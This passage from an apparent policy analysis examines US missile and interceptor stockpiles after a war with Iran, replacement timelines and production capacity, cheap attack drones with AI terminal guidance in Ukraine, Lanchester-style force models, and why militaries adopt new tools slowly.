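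The wait for newly ordered missiles matters less if earlier orders are still arriving. The air force bought almost 500 JASSMs a year over the past decade, so it is still receiving missiles it ordered long ago. In May, Park expected these deliveries to take several months to a year to replace the roughly 1,100 JASSMs used against Iran.

The Tomahawk is in a much worse position. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 a year over the past decade, almost all for the navy, and used more than 1,000 in 39 days. At that rate of purchase, replacing them would take nearly twelve years. The navy has asked for 785 in the 2027 budget. Park expects the first of these to arrive in March 2030, 34 months after the contract, which implies a signing around May 2027. The stock should return to its prewar level in late 2030.

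The 785 missiles would not be enough by themselves. If they arrive evenly over a year, at about 65 a month, some 590 will have come by the end of November 2030. Earlier orders would have to supply the remaining 400 or so. Some of those missiles are already arriving. Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war* reports 207 deliveries for 2026. Building 65 a month would also be about four times the recent output of Raytheon, the manufacturer.

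The May analysis projects that THAAD stocks will recover by the end of 2029 and stocks of the navy's Standard Missile interceptors by early 2029. Patriot's recovery depends on an order of 3,203 missiles, the first of which should arrive in May 2029. All these dates were projected before the summer's fighting, which used up more Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Recovery would also only restore the stock that General George had already considered too small.

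### What a production surge can shorten

The Pentagon's budget documents list three production rates for missiles. The minimum rate is enough to keep the production line open, the economical rate uses one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the maximum rate uses several shifts on the existing tooling. Exceeding the maximum rate requires new machines and often new buildings.

A higher production rate mainly shortens the last part of the lead time, the delivery of the lot. The next table divides the orders in the 2027 budget request by current output and by manufacturers' planned capacity, as if every missile went to the United States.

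| Weapon | Missiles requested | Current output per year | Time to build | Planned capacity per year | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 785 | Under 200 | About 4 years or more | Over 1,000 | About 9 months |
| THAAD | 857 | 96 | 8.9 years | 400 | 2.1 years |
| Patriot | 3,203 | 650 | 4.9 years | 2,000 | 1.6 years |

These savings are large, but they do not bring the first delivery much closer. CSIS says the time from contract to first delivery grew from about 24 months to 36 or more as orders exceeded capacity and a queue built up, so a faster production line might cut about a year. Making and assembling parts takes up most of the other two years.

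Manufacturers also have to build the planned capacity first. Lockheed Martin, which makes both Patriot and THAAD interceptors, expects to reach 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year only by 2030. Solid rocket motors are the tightest constraint, according to Gulf News, and Lockheed is also paying Boeing to triple its output of seekers, which guide interceptors in their last seconds. In the spring, Lockheed executives said they would hold back on expansion until the Pentagon had secured funding, according to Ynet's *Iran war drains US weapons supply*. The Pentagon has since signed seven-year contracts worth $35.3 billion for THAAD and $58.6 billion for Patriot. Cancian told the BBC, as quoted by Army Times, that in 2023 Congress funded the missiles that are arriving now.

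A government can also get missiles sooner by taking deliveries planned for other countries, though this doesn't increase the world's supply. About half of all new Patriots normally go to allies, and Japan may have to wait for 400 Tomahawks. Earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to the United States until April 2027. Newer ones show deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved itself ahead of its allies in the queue.

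### Making each interceptor go further

Software cannot build an interceptor, but it can make a stock last longer. If a battery fires n interceptors on average at each incoming missile, then

incoming missiles a stock can meet = stock / n.

A stock of 800 Patriots, about what CSIS thought was left in July, would work out as follows.

| Interceptors per incoming missile | Missiles that 800 interceptors can meet |
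|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 533 |
| 1.2 | 667 |
| 1 | 800 |

If better fire control, the software that selects targets and times shots, cuts the number of interceptors fired per target from 2 to 1.5, a stock of 800 lasts a third longer. That is equivalent to adding 267 interceptors, or about ten months of deliveries if the United States receives half of the 650 that Lockheed builds each year.

A defender can use fewer interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing a second only if the first misses. If each interceptor hits with probability p, this uses 1 + (1 − p), or 2 − p, interceptors on average, whereas firing two at once always uses two. The average is 1.5 if p is 0.5 and 1.2 if p is 0.8. If the shots are independent, the incoming missile gets through with probability (1 − p)² either way.

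A ballistic missile falls so fast that it may be too low for a second shot by the time the radar confirms that the first interceptor missed. Faster software can shorten this check, but only a radar that detects the missile earlier, or an interceptor that reaches it at a higher altitude, can add much time.

Software can also hold fire when a missile is heading for an empty field. If it could reliably pick out a quarter of incoming missiles as harmless, a battery that fires two interceptors at each of the others would average 1.5 per incoming missile. But if the software made a mistake, the battery would ignore a missile that then hits a barracks. In either case, computers near the battery do the calculation within seconds, so, as with drone software, a national lead in data centres adds little during the attack.

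No published figures show that software reduced the number of interceptors used per missile in the Iran war. The nearest evidence comes from the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen under President Biden. CSIS reports that the navy used fewer of its expensive interceptors because, with practice, it got better at shooting down drones and missiles with cheaper weapons. CSIS does not mention new software.

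Public totals are too crude to show whether the United States used interceptors more efficiently in 2026 than in 2025. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, and the United States used over 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. That is about 0.4 American interceptors per missile. In 2026 Iran had fired at least 2,200 missiles by November, by Bloomberg's estimate. CSIS's figures of about 1,500 Patriots and 200 THAADs give nearly 0.8 interceptors per missile, and substituting Bloomberg's lower figure of about 1,000 Patriots gives 0.55. The ratio rose on either figure, but this is weak evidence about efficiency because Israel fired its own interceptors in 2025, the Gulf states fired theirs in 2026, and the United States had more of its own bases to protect in 2026.

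American forces saved far more interceptors because Iran fired less. Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and CSIS found that launches had dropped by 90% after a week. The Israeli military said it had disabled 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. AI labour may have helped to find or rank launchers. If a launcher would have fired five more missiles, and each would have drawn two interceptors, destroying it with two cheap bombs saves ten interceptors. At current rates, Lockheed needs five or six days to build ten Patriot interceptors and more than a month to build ten THAAD interceptors, so an hour of good analysis can save as many interceptors as a factory builds in days or weeks. Launches may also have fallen because Iran was saving missiles or struggling to pass on orders after strikes on its leaders, and nobody has published an estimate of how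 much of the drop came from better targeting.

Production sets a harder limit in a long war. At 50 missiles a month, Iran can build 600 a year. Firing two Patriot interceptors at each would take 1,200 interceptors a year, and Lockheed builds about 650 for all its customers. Better fire control would reduce the need to 1.5 interceptors per missile, or 900 a year, which would close a little over half of the gap.

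### Launch cells, batteries and aircraft

American destroyers and cruisers carry their missiles in vertical cells built into the deck. They cannot yet reload these cells at sea, so they cannot use missiles stored on land until they return to port. CSIS estimates that such a ship typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks. A guided-missile submarine can carry 154.

The thousand or so Tomahawks fired at Iran could have been nearly all the navy had in the region, even though it had about 2,000 more elsewhere. Two submarines would account for 308. The other 700 would have needed at least 12 surface ships carrying the heaviest load, or more than twice as many carrying an average one. Once a ship's launch cells are empty, it has to sail to a port with the right equipment to reload. If a destroyer fires 40 Tomahawks in a day and then spends two weeks away reloading, it averages fewer than three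 a day. AI planners could stagger these trips so that some ships are always ready, but each ship's average would stay the same.

Planners must also divide a ship's launch cells between attack and defence. A cell that holds a Tomahawk can't hold a Standard Missile, so a ship loaded for more strikes has fewer shots at incoming missiles. Planners choose the mix before the ship sails, based on a guess about what the enemy will do. Better forecasts could improve that mix, which is another way analysis could get more use out of a fixed number of weapons.

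Aircraft return and rearm, so the limit on them is how many targets they can destroy per day. That rate depends on the number of bombs each target takes as well as the number dropped. Forces typically use several munitions on one target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. A jet with four bombs destroys two targets if each takes two bombs, and four if each takes one. Because bombs are so plentiful, choosing the aim point well mainly saves flights.

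The war left the United States with fewer THAAD interceptors than its launchers can hold, so new interceptors would now help more than new launchers, as long as the radars survive. The army has eight batteries, each with six launchers that hold eight interceptors apiece, so filling them all takes 384. The prewar stock of 452 was enough, but the 234 to 278 left in July would fill only five or six batteries. A full battery that fires two interceptors at each missile has to reload after 24 missiles. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, and Iran may have damaged or destroyed several. As Small Wars Journal points out, the interceptors are useless without the radars.

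## Cheap drones and the software that aims them

Advanced missiles take years to replace, so armed forces are also buying weapons cheap enough to lose by the thousand and relying on software to make them accurate. What these weapons achieve depends on three numbers:

hits = weapons launched × share that arrive × share of arrivals that hit.

Factories raise the number of drones launched, decoys and careful routes raise the share that arrive, and better aim raises the share of those that hit. Because the number of hits is the product of these three, improving two of them at once can have a large effect.

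Russia, for example, launched more than 34,000 long-range attack drones and decoys at Ukraine between January and the autumn of 2025, nearly nine times as many as in the same period of 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Ukraine destroyed 88% of them, down from 93% in 2024, so the share that got through rose from 7% to 12%. Combined with the increase in launches, this meant that about fifteen times as many drones got through, though some were decoys and others missed.

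### How many drones Ukraine and Russia build

Most drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into the target. Just Security puts their price at $300 to $400 and says Ukraine's output rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025.

Several estimates below come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and *Game of drones* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute. The figures for Russia come from Ukraine's General Staff, via RBC-Ukraine, and from Ukrainian military intelligence, via UNITED24 Media's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*.

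| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 2–2.2 million | About 4 million | 5–10 million |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | Over 1.5 million | About 3 million | Up to 9 million |
| Russia, FPV drones | – | About 4 million (implied) | Over 7 million (planned) |
| Russia, long-range drones and decoys | – | Just under 80,000 (implied) | 110,000 (planned) |

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2026 vary widely. In January a deputy defence minister announced a plan for 7 million. By July President Zelensky was speaking of 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts expect 5 or 6 million, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. Some of the larger numbers probably describe what factories could build with enough funding. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense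 Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, although the industry had built about 3 million in 2025.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). These figures measure one agency's purchases, not drone production, and some of the growth may come from orders that brigades or volunteers used to place themselves.

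Drone production has grown far faster than missile production. Ukraine's output roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so a force that relies on small drones can end a munitions shortage much sooner than one that relies on Tomahawks. Ukraine still had a shortage in late 2025. OSW estimated that a typical brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

### Parts, explosives and pilots

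A drone workshop mostly assembles parts that other companies make. Ukrainian manufacturers buy electric motors, lithium batteries, carbon fibre, cameras and electronics from China, according to OSW. The motors need strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes most of those too.

Optical fibre has become another bottleneck. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video and commands, so radio jamming has no effect on the drone. But 100,000 such drones, each with 15 kilometres of cable, would use 1.5 million kilometres of fibre, and about 90% of the fibre on the market comes from China.

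China could in principle cut off the supply. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine and the European Union, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data. Most of the goods reach Ukraine through other countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. If China banned exports only to Ukraine, goods would therefore probably still get through, and OSW thought China was unlikely to ban exports to everyone.

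Explosives get less attention than electronics. Arming 7 million drones a year with just one kilogram of explosive each would take 7,000 tonnes, enough to fill about 700,000 artillery shells at 10 kilograms each, so drones and shells may compete for the same supply. The United States buys drones and their warheads separately. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose five companies in a "lethality" contest as possible suppliers of warheads for its small drones.

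Drones also need pilots. Ukraine is recruiting 15,000 more, according to *Russia to Produce 7 Million FPV Drones in 2026*, a blog post by the aviation company MiGFlug. Each pilot normally flies one attack at a time, so a pilot who hits with one drone in two destroys far more in a week than one who hits with one in six. Software that improves aim therefore reduces the number of pilots, as well as drones, needed to destroy the same number of targets.

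### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. On an FPV drone, it usually runs on an add-on module smaller than a bar of soap, which holds a chip and sometimes a camera. A typical attack on a truck has five steps.

1. A reconnaissance drone finds the truck, and a pilot flies the attack drone towards it by radio.
2. A few hundred metres away, the pilot sees the truck on a screen and marks it.
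3. The module searches each new frame of video, 30 or more a second, for the object the pilot marked.
4. It calculates how far the truck is from the point the drone is heading for and corrects the course.
5. It repeats the search and the correction until impact, even if the radio link fails.

The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The module helps at this stage because the drone is descending towards its target, where hills and buildings can block the radio signal and the defender is likely to have placed jammers. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones both sides used in 2024.

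The module does not find the truck or decide that it is worth hitting. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target, the module has nothing to follow. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Ukrainian and Russian AI drones in 2025 still relied on an operator to identify targets. In October 2025 OSW reported that poor video often disrupted the tracking and the software could not reliably steer to a weak spot on a tank.

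The technology has spread quickly since then. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that by July 2026 guidance software had largely solved the jamming problem, first on FPV drones and then on larger ones that hit supply convoys far behind the front.

### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes the report as saying that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Bondar also describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", but going from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of those ranges, would be fivefold. CSIS discussed the technology with Ukraine's military and drone companies, and ranges this wide look more like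 estimates from those sources than a count of launches.

The TFL-1 hit in all ten trial launches, but the 412th Nemesis Brigade, which bought 100 modules, reported hits in only about half of its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Both samples are small, and ten hits in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The brigade's result is still the better guide to wartime performance, because targets in a trial seldom hide or jam.

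A hit also does not always destroy the target. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but 60–80% of FPV strikes failed to destroy their targets, partly because of armour. It is unclear from these figures how often drones without guidance hit in 2024. The rate could be 15% or much more, depending on whether the count starts at launch or at the final approach.

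As with targeting software, a fair test would hand out the modules at random, and it would also have to count every launch.

Even with this uncertainty, the modules look like a bargain. The TFL-1 costs under $100. In the next table, a module adds $100 to the price of a $400 drone.

| | Share of launched drones that hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, midpoint of Bondar's range | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 |
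| Guidance, Nemesis Brigade's result | 50% | 2 | $1,000 |
| Guidance, midpoint of Bondar's range | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |

Guidance software was scarce here, and adding it increased hits nearly as much as adding factories would have. At the brigade's rate, a million drones with guidance hit as many targets as 3.3 million without it. Tripling factory output would take a year or two and require three times as many motors, batteries and pilots. If unguided drones really hit 30% of the time, the gain falls to 1.7 times, which is still far more than the gain from spending the extra $100 on more drones.

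Better guidance can add only so many hits if the other terms of the formula stay fixed. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target. If 25% of those hit, the unit gets 15 hits. Guidance that raises the hit rate to 80% would bring the total to 48, and perfect guidance would bring it to 60. To get more hits than that, the unit would have to launch more drones or get more of them past the jammers.

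### Small chips on the drone, large chips in the data centre

The chips in these modules are very different from those in data centres. Steering towards a marked truck takes a small, single-purpose model, which has to run on the drone so that it keeps working when jamming cuts the link. The number of drones that can carry guidance therefore depends on how many small chips, cameras and circuit boards a country's factories can get, not on its data centres.

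Larger drones can carry more computing power. The German company Quantum Systems fits its Vector reconnaissance drone with Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that processes images in flight, according to CSIS.

Data centres help to train the models, but the cost per drone is low because one trained model can run on a million drones. Collecting and labelling the footage is often harder than training. A Ukrainian defence ministry team called Avengers needed volunteers and private companies to label its images, and found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. The company behind Zvook, a microphone network that detects incoming drones by sound, needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound to retrain its software. It then updates all its sensors remotely. AI workers could speed up the labelling, programming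 and testing, but somebody still has to record the new drone in flight.

Computing power was scarce elsewhere in the Ukrainian army. VEZHA, a live-video system that analyses footage from reconnaissance drones, applied its AI to recorded video only in the hardest cases, such as blurred or high-altitude footage, because the analysis used so much computing power. With more chips, it could have examined all the recordings. A lead in data centres would therefore help Ukraine search its video, though it would not equip more drones with guidance.

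### What the United States has ordered and what it has received

American factories made about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites. Ukraine made more than that in an average fortnight of 2025. The Pentagon had already tried to catch up with its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. At the deadline, the press reported hundreds.

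The current effort, Drone Dominance, began in December 2025. It buys drones in rounds called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the competing models and the best companies get orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* sets out the original plan to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives the same total, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Officials have since given lower totals. Brest (2026), in *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, reports roughly 300,000, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports more than 200,000.

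The companies that won the first round were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. More than five months after the contest ended, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the programme's tracker, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026), and some of those were still awaiting inspection. The likely cause of the delay is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors, since American law bars many Chinese parts from military drones. The second round is the first to ban Chinese brushless motors and battery packs as well, so the shortage could get worse before new American suppliers catch up.

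At that pace of about 2,500 a month, the Pentagon would have roughly 50,000 drones by the end of 2027. Reaching 340,000 would take more than 20,000 a month.

The price per drone has not fallen yet. Brest reports $150 million for 30,000 drones in the first round and $300 million for 60,000 in the second, which is $5,000 each in both rounds. To reach 340,000 drones within the programme's $1.1 billion, the remaining 250,000 would have to cost $2,600 each. But the drones have improved. Only 24% of those in the first contest flew 10 kilometres, while in the second all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres.

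The United States is also planning cheaper cruise missiles. The next table separates these plans from weapons in hand.

| Programme | Planned | Ordered or agreed | Received or due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 340,000 by the end of 2027 | About 90,000 | 13,440 received by 25 August 2026 |
| Low-Cost Containerized Missiles, fired from the ground | About 10,000 by early 2030 | Framework agreements | First 1,000 due in 2027 |
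| Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, fired from aircraft | Over 27,000 over five years | Framework agreements | 1,000 requested for 2027 |

A framework agreement states how many missiles the Pentagon intends to buy, so that companies will invest in factories. Congress still has to fund the purchases and the Pentagon has to sign contracts, and CSIS warns that either step could fail. If the schedule holds, the ground-launched missiles will start to arrive well before a newly ordered Tomahawk would.

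Some cheap weapons have already reached troops. LUCAS is an American copy of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. It has a range of 500 miles and costs $55,000, so 47 of them cost as much as one JASSM. The United States first used it in combat in the Iran war, but has not published a full assessment of how it performed. The Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Many of these are probably LUCAS drones.

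The army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones at under $10,000 each. They are meant for slow targets such as the Shahed drone and cannot stop a ballistic missile, but each Shahed they destroy saves a Patriot interceptor for a missile that only a Patriot can hit.

More weapons will need more targets, but the two cruise missile programmes together total only about 37,000 missiles over several years. At its reported rate of 5,000 targets a day, Maven could prepare one for each missile in eight days.

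### When numbers beat quality

RAND's example of 950 cheap aircraft that defeat 300 better ones rests on a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose each good aircraft destroys enemies nine times as fast as each cheap one. If A is the number of good aircraft and B the number of cheap ones, then in suitable units of time

dA/dt = −B and dB/dt = −9A.

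Each side loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the two sides have A and B aircraft left, and each aircraft on the first side is nine times as effective as one on the second, then 9A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

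The 300 good aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The 950 cheap ones have 950², or 902,500. The difference is 92,500, and its square root is 304, so the cheap side wins with about 304 aircraft left.

The ninefold edge is the advantage that RAND's researchers credit to the German Me 262 jet over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, according to ScienceBlog. They suggest it is about as large as any side can achieve against a capable enemy. They estimate that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 cheap aircraft cost as much as 202 expensive ones, so the side that wins with them also spends a third less. With equal budgets, the expensive aircraft would need to be 22 times as good (4.7 squared) to draw.

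The low price may not last. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of rising fighter costs, warns that autonomous aircraft can become more expensive too. If the cost ratio fell below 3, the expensive side's ninefold edge would let it win at equal budgets.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach and shoot at every enemy, that pilots or software switch to a new target as soon as one is destroyed, and that nobody retreats or runs out of ammunition. Small departures from these assumptions reverse the result.

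| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap side | 304 |
| 850 cheap aircraft instead of 950 | Expensive side | 99 |
| The 950 arrive in two equal waves | Expensive side | 200 |
| Half of the cheap side's shots go to targets already destroyed | Expensive side | 200 |
| The aircraft fight one-on-one duels | Expensive side | 194 |

In duels a larger force cannot gang up on the enemy, so strength is simply quality times number, or 2,700 against 950.

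Two of these defeats are failures of coordination. Good software could plan better than a human staff how to get 950 aircraft to the same place at the same time and give each a different target. AI labour could therefore make a losing swarm win, provided the aircraft exist and their bases can launch that many together. Software in a data centre could do some of the planning before take-off, but software on the aircraft would have to choose targets during the fight whenever the enemy jams their links.

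Missile attacks fit the square law poorly because the weapons arrive in bursts. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* names a second model, Hughes's salvo equations, which account for how many incoming weapons a defender can stop. In a simple version, a ship can shoot down 40 drones in one attack. If 50 arrive, 10 get through, and if 100 arrive, 60 get through, so doubling the attack produces six times as many hits. If the 100 drones instead arrive in three groups of about 33, and the ship has time to reload between them, none get through.

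### What cheap drones cannot replace

Drones with more range and explosive power cost more and are produced in smaller numbers. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (Hammes, 2025) gives figures for two Ukrainian long-range weapons as of autumn 2025.

| Weapon | Range | Warhead | Monthly output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About 10–20 km | A few kilograms | About 250,000 |
| FP-1 | 1,600 km | Up to 120 kg | About 3,000 |
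| FP-5 Flamingo | 3,000 km | 1,000 kg | 50 |

Ukraine built about 5,000 FPV drones for every Flamingo. The manufacturer planned to reach seven Flamingos a day by the end of 2025, which is still only about 210 a month. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, argues that the United States should switch to weapons of this kind, but he also points out that both armies in Ukraine still fire hundreds of thousands of artillery rounds.

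Several small warheads cannot always replace a large one. China's Sunflower, an improved version of the Shahed, flies 2,000 kilometres with a 40-kilogram warhead, so eleven of them carry about as much as one 1,000-pound bomb. Those eleven warheads may work well against parked aircraft, fuel tanks or radars, where a small explosion in the right place is enough. They do little to a bunker under several metres of concrete, because each one goes off at the surface.

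Every protection against jamming has a drawback. Fibre-optic cable, which involves no AI, makes a drone immune to jamming but adds weight, so the drone needs a bigger battery and carries a smaller charge. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024, while Ukraine had dropped the idea to concentrate on AI guidance. OSW counts their mass use among the key advantages that helped Russia push Ukraine out of Kursk, and Ukraine then had to build its own. Terminal guidance covers only the last stretch of a flight, so a long-range drone also needs a way to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals. The Sunflower navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images.

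Drones also go out of date faster than missiles. Travis Metz, the acting head of the Pentagon unit that runs Drone Dominance, told Brest that drones should go straight to the troops because they quickly become outdated in warehouses. Metz also said American forces need hundreds of thousands for training alone. If so, most of the 340,000 might never become a wartime reserve.

Low speed limits cheap drones against moving targets, so a force with slow weapons gains a lot from faster staff work. Russia's jet-powered Shahed flies at up to 500 kilometres an hour, and the propeller version is much slower. In the earlier example of a missile launcher in the open, human staff work left 10 minutes for the flight, so a jet Shahed would have to be launched from within 83 kilometres. If AI labour cuts the decision to half a minute, the drone can be launched from 204 kilometres away.

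## Doctrine, training and organisation: why forces absorb new tools slowly

A force can buy good software and plenty of drones and still fight as it did before. Its staff may keep copying data by hand because nobody has linked the new program to the old ones, or its officers may ignore the program's recommendations because they have never practised with it. To get the full benefit, a military usually has to change its doctrine (its agreed methods for organising, training and fighting), which takes longer than installing software.

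### From delivery to use

Suppose an artillery brigade receives an AI tool that proposes which guns should fire at which targets. The tool needs data on where friendly units are, how much ammunition each gun has and what the drones overhead can detect. Other organisations own much of this data and store it in their own formats, and some of it has a secrecy classification that bars it from the brigade's network.

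The tool also needs security approval to run on that network, which can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on a September 2026 talk by the Pentagon's AI chief. Congress also funds research, purchases and daily operations separately, and software that its makers revise every week falls partly under all three. A commander with money left over from the budget for fuel and spare parts cannot simply spend it on developing software.

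Staff then have to learn when the tool is likely to be wrong, which is harder than learning to operate it. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) argues that new equipment will not be enough unless the army teaches its leaders how such systems turn data into recommendations. There is little evidence on the best way to teach this. A RAND report described in Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) recommends short AI certificates for officers, but advises starting with pilot programmes because it found so few assessments of such certificates in armed forces.

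If the tool does much of the planners' work, the brigade may also need a different staff. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for AI agents. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that giving every section an AI assistant while keeping the same organisation chart misses the larger opportunity. It proposes cutting the people who produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. Cutting too many people would leave nobody to take over when the network fails or a section chief dies.

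Finally, the brigade has to rehearse with everyone its plans depend on. Suppose the tool cuts the brigade's own planning from 15 minutes to half a minute, but the air staff still need 10 minutes to move aircraft out of the shells' path. The total falls from 25 minutes to 10.5, and improving the tool further cannot bring it below 10.

AI labour can shorten some of these steps, mainly the paperwork. Stanley said the Pentagon was testing AI that drafts routine contract language, since about 90% of the terms are standard.

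### Horowitz: money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz gives the best-known theory of why some forces adopt new methods and others do not. He argues that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Innovations cost a military less when they also have civilian uses, because private firms pay for much of the development. Organisations change more easily when they are young, spend money on experiments and define their job by its purpose rather than by a favourite method.

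| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | A small group of states that could pay |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly newer armed groups |

His clearest naval example is the aircraft carrier. Britain pioneered it, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had overtaken Britain in using carriers as a fleet's main striking force. The Royal Air Force controlled the Royal Navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars. Even a cheap method can spread unevenly, as suicide bombing did. Older groups with settled ways of fighting, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it.

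CSET, the Georgetown research centre, similarly says that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage by finding better ways to organise and use them. This probably overstates the role of doctrine, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers working together, and the United States later built far more carriers than Japan could.

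One serious objection to Horowitz's theory is that a state may reject an innovation because it has no use for it. Germany and the Soviet Union expected to fight mainly on land, so their lack of carrier fleets is weak evidence of how adaptable their navies were. Likewise, the IRA may have avoided suicide bombing for fear of losing supporters. It is also much easier to call an organisation adaptable after it has adapted than to predict that it will.

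If the theory is right, AI staff tools should reach many armed forces quickly, because commercial firms have already paid for most of their development. The lasting advantage would then go to the forces that reorganise around these tools, and a sevenfold lead in chips would matter less than it seems.

### Biddle: how forces fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces explains more about who wins than their technology or numbers do. He says that since 1918, the armies that survive modern firepower have relied on a demanding set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to stop them from shooting back. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve.

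His main evidence comes from battles in which technology or numbers pointed to a different result. In March 1918, after years of stalemate, the German army broke through British lines with almost no tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans had and a huge air bombardment, but a deep German defence stopped them from breaking through.

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle also used a computer simulation to refight a one-sided American victory over Iraqi tanks in 1991 under different assumptions. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept their advanced equipment. He concluded that American technology had been so effective because it could exploit Iraqi mistakes. In the terms used earlier, skill and technology are complements, so AI labour should add most to a force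 that already fights well.

However, Biddle developed the theory for large land battles, where soldiers can hide among hills and buildings. A ship on open water has much less cover, so his evidence is a weaker guide to naval war. Critics can also object that skill is hard to measure separately from results, since analysts who know which side lost can nearly always find mistakes it made. The simulation partly avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time, but its results depend on how well its rules match real combat.

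### The 2025 audit of American command and control

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services and allies, an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It requested more than $1.4 billion for this in the 2025 budget. GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, assessed the effort's progress in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Between December 2022 and April 2025, its auditors reviewed plans, some of them classified, and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations.

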